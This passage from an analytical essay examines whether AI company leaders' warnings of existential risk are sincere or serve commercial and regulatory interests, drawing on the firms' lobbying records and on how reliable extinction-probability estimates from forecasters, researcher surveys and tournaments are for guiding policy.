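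Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied in 2023 that it would be reckless either to focus only on present harms or to ignore them. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested the charge in three experiments with 10,800 participants, published in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. However, the experiments measured public opinion, and Ng was concerned about lawmakers' time and attention, which are much scarcer.

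### Alexander's reply

In October, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) called all three charges "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*. He first argued that experts outside the companies are just as concerned, citing a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to invent deep learning. He also listed people who had made sacrifices to leave the industry. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

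This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear to sell products or win favourable rules. It does not answer the charge that the warnings are a distraction, because warnings from professors can take up senators' time as easily as warnings from chief executives. Alexander's outsiders also have closer ties to the industry than he suggests. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, and Christiano, whom Alexander counts among the people who left, has since joined OpenAI's board.

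The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) argues in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* that nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the rationalist movement, an online community devoted to clear reasoning, and that its members have "talked themselves into the same extreme belief structures". He has no doubt that the people giving the warnings are sincere, but he questions whether they are right.

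Alexander's second point, which Bourgon also made, was that the leaders were worried before they had companies to promote. Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence with Yudkowsky in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers neglected safety, and that he hoped they would cooperate. That year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

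Given this history, it is hard to believe that Amodei made up his fears to sell software. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, published on openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger called the broader claim that such warnings are a publicity stunt "demonstrably false" because the concerns go back decades, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products.

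However, a person who has sincerely held a belief for a decade can still use it commercially by choosing when to voice it, how loudly, and in support of which bill. Amodei's history also doesn't show that anyone else is sincere. If Hedley remembers correctly, Brockman and Amodei had very different priorities while working at the same company.

Alexander's third point was that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", and the events of 2026 partly support him. According to Kahn, the technology investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and feeding opposition to data centres. The warnings have also given plaintiffs something to quote in court. Huang has sold enormous numbers of chips while dismissing talk of catastrophe, so fear is hardly necessary for sales. This is evidence against a deliberate marketing or capture plan, but companies could still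 profit from warnings they gave for other reasons.

### Why worried companies keep building

Like Soares, the economist Dean Baker (2026) asks in *The Big Whine* why worried companies don't stop. He compares them to a fertiliser maker that announces its product causes cancer and keeps shipping truckloads of it.

A company could sincerely believe its warnings and still keep building because its rivals would carry on if it stopped, a point Soares and Yudkowsky also make. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) says he would prefer a global pause, but his fallback is for the companies most concerned about alignment to stay ahead and then stop at the last moment. A company with a six-month lead could use that time to study a system on the brink of superintelligence before a less careful competitor caught up.

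In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) objected that this plan and an openly nationalistic race "amount to basically the exact same thing" in practice, since both tell the good side to accelerate. The plans differ at the end, when the careful company is supposed to stop, but until then outsiders can't tell whether a company will stop or only says it will. Lobbying is a better test of sincerity for now, because companies have already had several chances to support or oppose limits that would also apply to their competitors.

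### What the companies lobbied for

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is at odds with its public requests for regulation. In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that the company had lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper for European officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, a label that would have brought strict legal duties. On 16 May 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Eight days later he said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

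In the United States, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly taken different sides.

| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | Opposed it and called for federal rules instead | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements | Endorsed it |
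| Federal override of state AI laws (2025) | Asked the White House for it | Opposed a ten-year moratorium on state laws, but preferred a single federal standard |
| Massachusetts frontier safety bill (2026) | Endorsed a version without the testing and penalties that Anthropic backed | Endorsed a version with independent tests every six months and civil penalties |

SB 1047, a California bill, was the hardest test of the companies' sincerity. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI told the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Google and Meta also opposed it, while Musk supported it. Anthropic's first letter asked Wiener to limit enforcement mostly to cases where harm had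 already occurred. After Wiener amended the bill, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that it was probably worth having, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed it.

The companies and their executives have also taken sides in elections. Andreessen's firm and Brockman helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and campaigns against a patchwork of state AI laws. Brockman's donation was personal, so it is weaker evidence about OpenAI than the company's own letters. Meta financed separate groups to back candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group Carson helped found that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

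In June 2026 Amodei publicly asked for a government able to block dangerous models, but Anthropic's draft bill would have created a power much harder to use than his essay seemed to promise. The company had been circulating the confidential bill in Congress before Politico published it in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would have needed no licence, and the bill would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

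OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which they should have welcomed if they were using fear to obtain strict rules that only they could afford to follow. Anthropic fits this account of regulatory capture somewhat better because it asks for regulation, but the laws it has backed apply mainly to companies like itself. The record is more consistent with a milder form of capture, in which a company accepts that rules are coming and tries to make them easy to comply with.

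OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 could mean that its leaders never believed their warnings. It could also mean that they were sincere and wanted national or international rules for every developer, but preferred no limits to limits that bound only OpenAI. Because the bill would also have covered OpenAI's main American competitors, this second explanation works only if OpenAI was worried about Chinese developers or thought California would write bad rules.

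Executives' private planning is another hint that the warnings are sincere. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) relays an Axios report that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are planning for the political revolt that might follow an AI catastrophe, most likely a large cyberattack. They reportedly think no regulation can pass now and want to influence the rules that leaders turn to afterwards. OpenAI said that its exercises cover many scenarios and treat none as inevitable. If the report is right, the executives expect serious trouble and also hope to shape the response to it, so their warnings may be partly sincere and partly self-serving.

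### Control from outside the industry

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the public doesn't need to decide whether the leaders are sincere. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but not that Altman's or Musk's is, and notes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that Amodei's proposals would require other companies to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Exempting startups would not address this complaint, because Anthropic's advantage would be over other frontier labs.

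Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, which Amodei compared to the supervisors who sit inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator who depends on an AI company for access, and who could earn several times as much by joining it, has strong reasons not to offend it. Karpf thinks the evaluators look more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

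Karpf fears that the companies will make a great many things worse in the rush to build superintelligence, and that they will drop any promise that becomes inconvenient. He doesn't expect superintelligence to kill everyone. His case for outside control rests on the companies' incentives, so it would hold even if every leader's p(doom) were insincere or mistaken.

Karpf is almost as doubtful about the government that would have to regulate AI. He expects no sensible regulation from the Trump administration and thinks the federal government will need years to rebuild the expertise it has lost. In the meantime, he wants to slow the industry mainly through local fights against new data centres.

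## Are the probabilities reliable enough to guide policy?

A sincere estimate can still be a poor guide to policy if the person giving it had no good way of arriving at a number. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that this is true of every extinction estimate in the policy debate. Narayanan and Kapoor, both Princeton computer scientists, object to governments acting on such forecasts, but not to making them as an academic exercise. They point out that people would ask for evidence if the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years.

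### Where a probability can come from

People usually estimate a risk by counting how often something similar has happened. An insurer works out a driver's chance of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form the reference class. Forecasters have tried several reference classes for AI, including animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps anyone judge whether developers can build superintelligence or would lose control of it. They accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree. When forecasters considered a Greek exit from the eurozone in 2015, no country had ever left, but they could compare it with failed negotiations or withdrawals from other international agreements. Extinction caused by AI is much less like anything on record.

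A forecaster who lacks past cases can sometimes work from a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate roughly how large an asteroid must be for its impact to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no equivalent theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as a brain, but even if they are right, they still wouldn't know whether people could control the AI.

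The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgement. It can be reasonable to trust a forecaster's unexplained hunch if their earlier ones were well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on everyday events is little evidence of accuracy on rare ones. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a probability below 1%. That forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million danger 10,000 times too high. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this error would affect only 1% of forecasts and barely worsen the score on each. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that showing reliably which forecaster was better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier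 score, both standard scoring rules.

Those totals are large partly because the imaginary forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference between them. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough. Testing people on rare events is therefore hard but not hopeless. But a good record on floods and bank failures wouldn't demonstrate any skill at forecasting human extinction, which is the greater difficulty.

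The lab leaders' figures are also too high for this argument to apply well. A forecaster who habitually gave a 25% chance to things that happen 1% of the time would be easy to catch within a few dozen questions. But the leaders gave their estimates in interviews, not in scored tournaments, and extinction can happen only once.

Narayanan and Kapoor add the political argument that a government owes people a reason when it restricts their freedom, especially if the burden falls unevenly, whereas someone picking a horse in the Kentucky Derby owes nobody a reason. Companies and users who would lose from a limit on open models could fairly ask why they should accept it because of a number nobody can explain. People who object that bystanders never consented to the risk are applying the same principle to the labs.

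Officials may also misread the numbers they get. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her views as techno-optimistic because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say 15% is about a thousand times higher than they would associate with techno-optimism.

### What tournaments and surveys have found

The most elaborate attempt to get better estimates was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) spent months estimating risks and trying to persuade one another. The organisers could not check forecasts for 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's answers.

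In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor looked for quantitative models in the forecasters' written reasons but found speculation, such as a scenario in which AI accidentally wipes out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

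By 2025, some of the tournament's shorter-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and AI experts had both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Across that question and three benchmark tests, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

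This result weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who uses the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', but it doesn't show that the experts were right about extinction. A forecast of extinction multiplies the chance that someone builds superintelligence by the chance that it then kills everyone. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by multiplying 50% by 0.76%. Raising the chance of superintelligence to 100% would only double the forecast to 0.76%, about a quarter of the experts' median. A mathematics medal is evidence about how fast AI is improving, but it is hardly evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

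Near-term forecasts can still help with other decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour forecasting milestones such as economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports one wave of a monthly panel that makes such forecasts. That wave, in April and May 2026, covered the timing of rapid AI progress and AI's effects on the United States over 20 years.

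Surveys reach more people than tournaments but require much less work from each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction, or people's permanent and similarly severe loss of power, was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question's wording, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

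Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey might have leaned towards alarmism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defended its method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so unconcerned researchers weren't quitting partway through. Only 15% of those contacted took part, which Grace considers normal for a survey of this kind. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was also 5%.

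That is good evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers pushed the median up. But if people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, the 5% figure may reflect less expertise than it seems to, and be little more than a way of saying "unlikely but possible". Grace ran the survey again in 2024 and published the results in 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*.

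Groups that care more about the danger give much higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with a range of 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, not just AI, and one respondent put extinction itself below 10%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people who came to a Harvard event on the subject, before they heard the speakers.

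| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI, no date | 5% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI | 40–60% band |

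Some of the spread comes from differences in the questions, and some from AI's rapid progress between 2022 and 2026. Much of the rest is probably a selection effect, since people who think the danger is remote seldom make a career of preventing it or attend talks about it. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same effect inflates estimates among AI researchers, many of whom entered the field because they believed AI could change the world.

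Lab leaders are an even more selected group. Someone who expected little from AI would have no reason to found a company to build superintelligence, and someone who thought it would almost certainly kill everyone would have a strong reason not to. This selection could therefore exclude people with very low or very high estimates. Whatever the true risk, we would expect those who remain to give estimates roughly like Amodei's 10–25%.

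Campaigners often cite the surveys and the leaders together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal for a treaty, lists the 2023 survey alongside warnings from Amodei, Altman and Musk as grounds for halting the race. The agreement between researchers and executives would be stronger evidence if they had reached their views independently, but they read many of the same arguments, and averaging their answers can't remove any mistake they share.

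### The case for using rough numbers

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, but vaguer ones. Calling a risk "negligible", for example, is a forecast that readers will interpret differently. She recalled a Metaculus question, opened in December 2021, on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The users' combined forecast rose from 34% on 15 December to 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Over the same weeks, some commentators had confidently predicted in print that there would be no invasion.

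The example illustrates the value of updating a probability as evidence comes in. But war is easier to forecast than extinction, because there are many past wars to compare it with and, in this case, the outcome was known within weeks. Hickman acknowledges that AI risk lacks a clear reference class, but says the same is true of nuclear escalation, which governments have to think about anyway.

She also argues that giving numbers helps people see why they disagree. In her example, one person puts the extinction risk at one in a million, but would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, which they give a 1% chance. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the starting estimate. The mistake partly supports her argument, since nobody could have found it if the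 person had only said "very unlikely".

Grace makes a related argument in AI Impacts' defence of the survey. She writes that a government is betting on a guess about the benefits and harms of a technology whether it rushes or regulates it, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. But she doesn't consider the forecasts highly reliable, and would usually rather see them prompt urgent, dedicated analysis than have anyone act on the exact numbers. Her position is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's than the dispute over her survey suggests.

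*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also defends using subjective estimates to inform policy, while accepting that nobody has access to an objective probability. The individual estimates it lists range from below 0.01%, for LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Such a wide range is a reason to investigate, but a legislator could pick an estimate from it to support almost any policy.

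Not knowing the risk isn't a reason to treat it as small. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. If he is right that the answers will come too late, a government that waits for a well-founded probability has in practice chosen to let development continue.

Narayanan and Kapoor recognised this difficulty in 2024. They wanted governments to choose policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they also told governments to reject restrictions on AI development, because they thought such restrictions would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commenting on their essay asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate. The reader accepted their test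 but wanted policies to also help if the risk is high.

More recently, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they believe people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit the pace of its effects. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and say the most neglected is resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

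They also want to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement instead of relying on forecasts. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, which they plan to repeat with newer models, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Amodei, by contrast, claims that recursive self-improvement is already speeding up progress. This disagreement is much easier to settle than one about p(doom), because researchers can keep testing what the agents do.

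Resilience is attractive because better computer security and disease surveillance would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. But they would help much less against the rogue superintelligence that worries Soares. A government that adopts only measures that are useful at every level of risk will therefore omit some of the measures that matter most when the risk is high.

### From a probability to a policy

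Suppose a government wants to compare a policy's benefit with its cost. Let p be the risk of extinction without the policy, r the share of that risk the policy removes, and L the loss if extinction happens. The policy is worth adopting if:

p × r × L > cost

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If p is 10% and the policy removes 1% of the risk, lowering it from 10% to 9.9%, it saves an expected 0.10 × 0.01 × 8.2 billion, or 8.2 million, lives. If p is a hundred times smaller, at 0.1%, it saves an expected 82,000 lives.

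Whether that hundredfold difference matters depends on the policy's cost. At an illustrative $1 million per life, the policy is worth $8.2 trillion in the first case and $82 billion in the second. A $1 billion policy would easily be worth adopting in either case, but a $1 trillion policy would be worth adopting only at the higher risk, so the government would need to know which estimate was closer to the truth. L could also be far larger if it included everyone who might otherwise be born. Narayanan and Kapoor compare that reasoning to Pascal's wager, because a large enough loss makes even a tiny probability outweigh everything else.

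The leaders' figures supply only p, and they may not supply the right one. In the formula, p should be the risk without the policy, but an estimate like Amodei's already reflects some expectation of how companies and governments will behave. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that this baseline is unusually hard to define for AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies work on controlling their systems as part of ordinary product development, so a forecast that assumed no safety effort would describe a world that nobody expects.

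No chief executive's p(doom) includes an estimate of r or of the cost. An error in r matters as much as an error in p, because the formula multiplies them. If the policy removed 0.01% of the risk instead of 1%, the saving at p = 10% would also fall to 82,000 lives.

r could even be negative. A rule that slowed careful developers while less careful ones carried on might increase the danger, which is one way a restriction could backfire. With r at −1%, the policy would cost 82,000 lives in expectation if p were 0.1%, and 8.2 million if p were 10%. A higher p(doom) makes a policy that works more valuable, but it also makes a policy that backfires more deadly.
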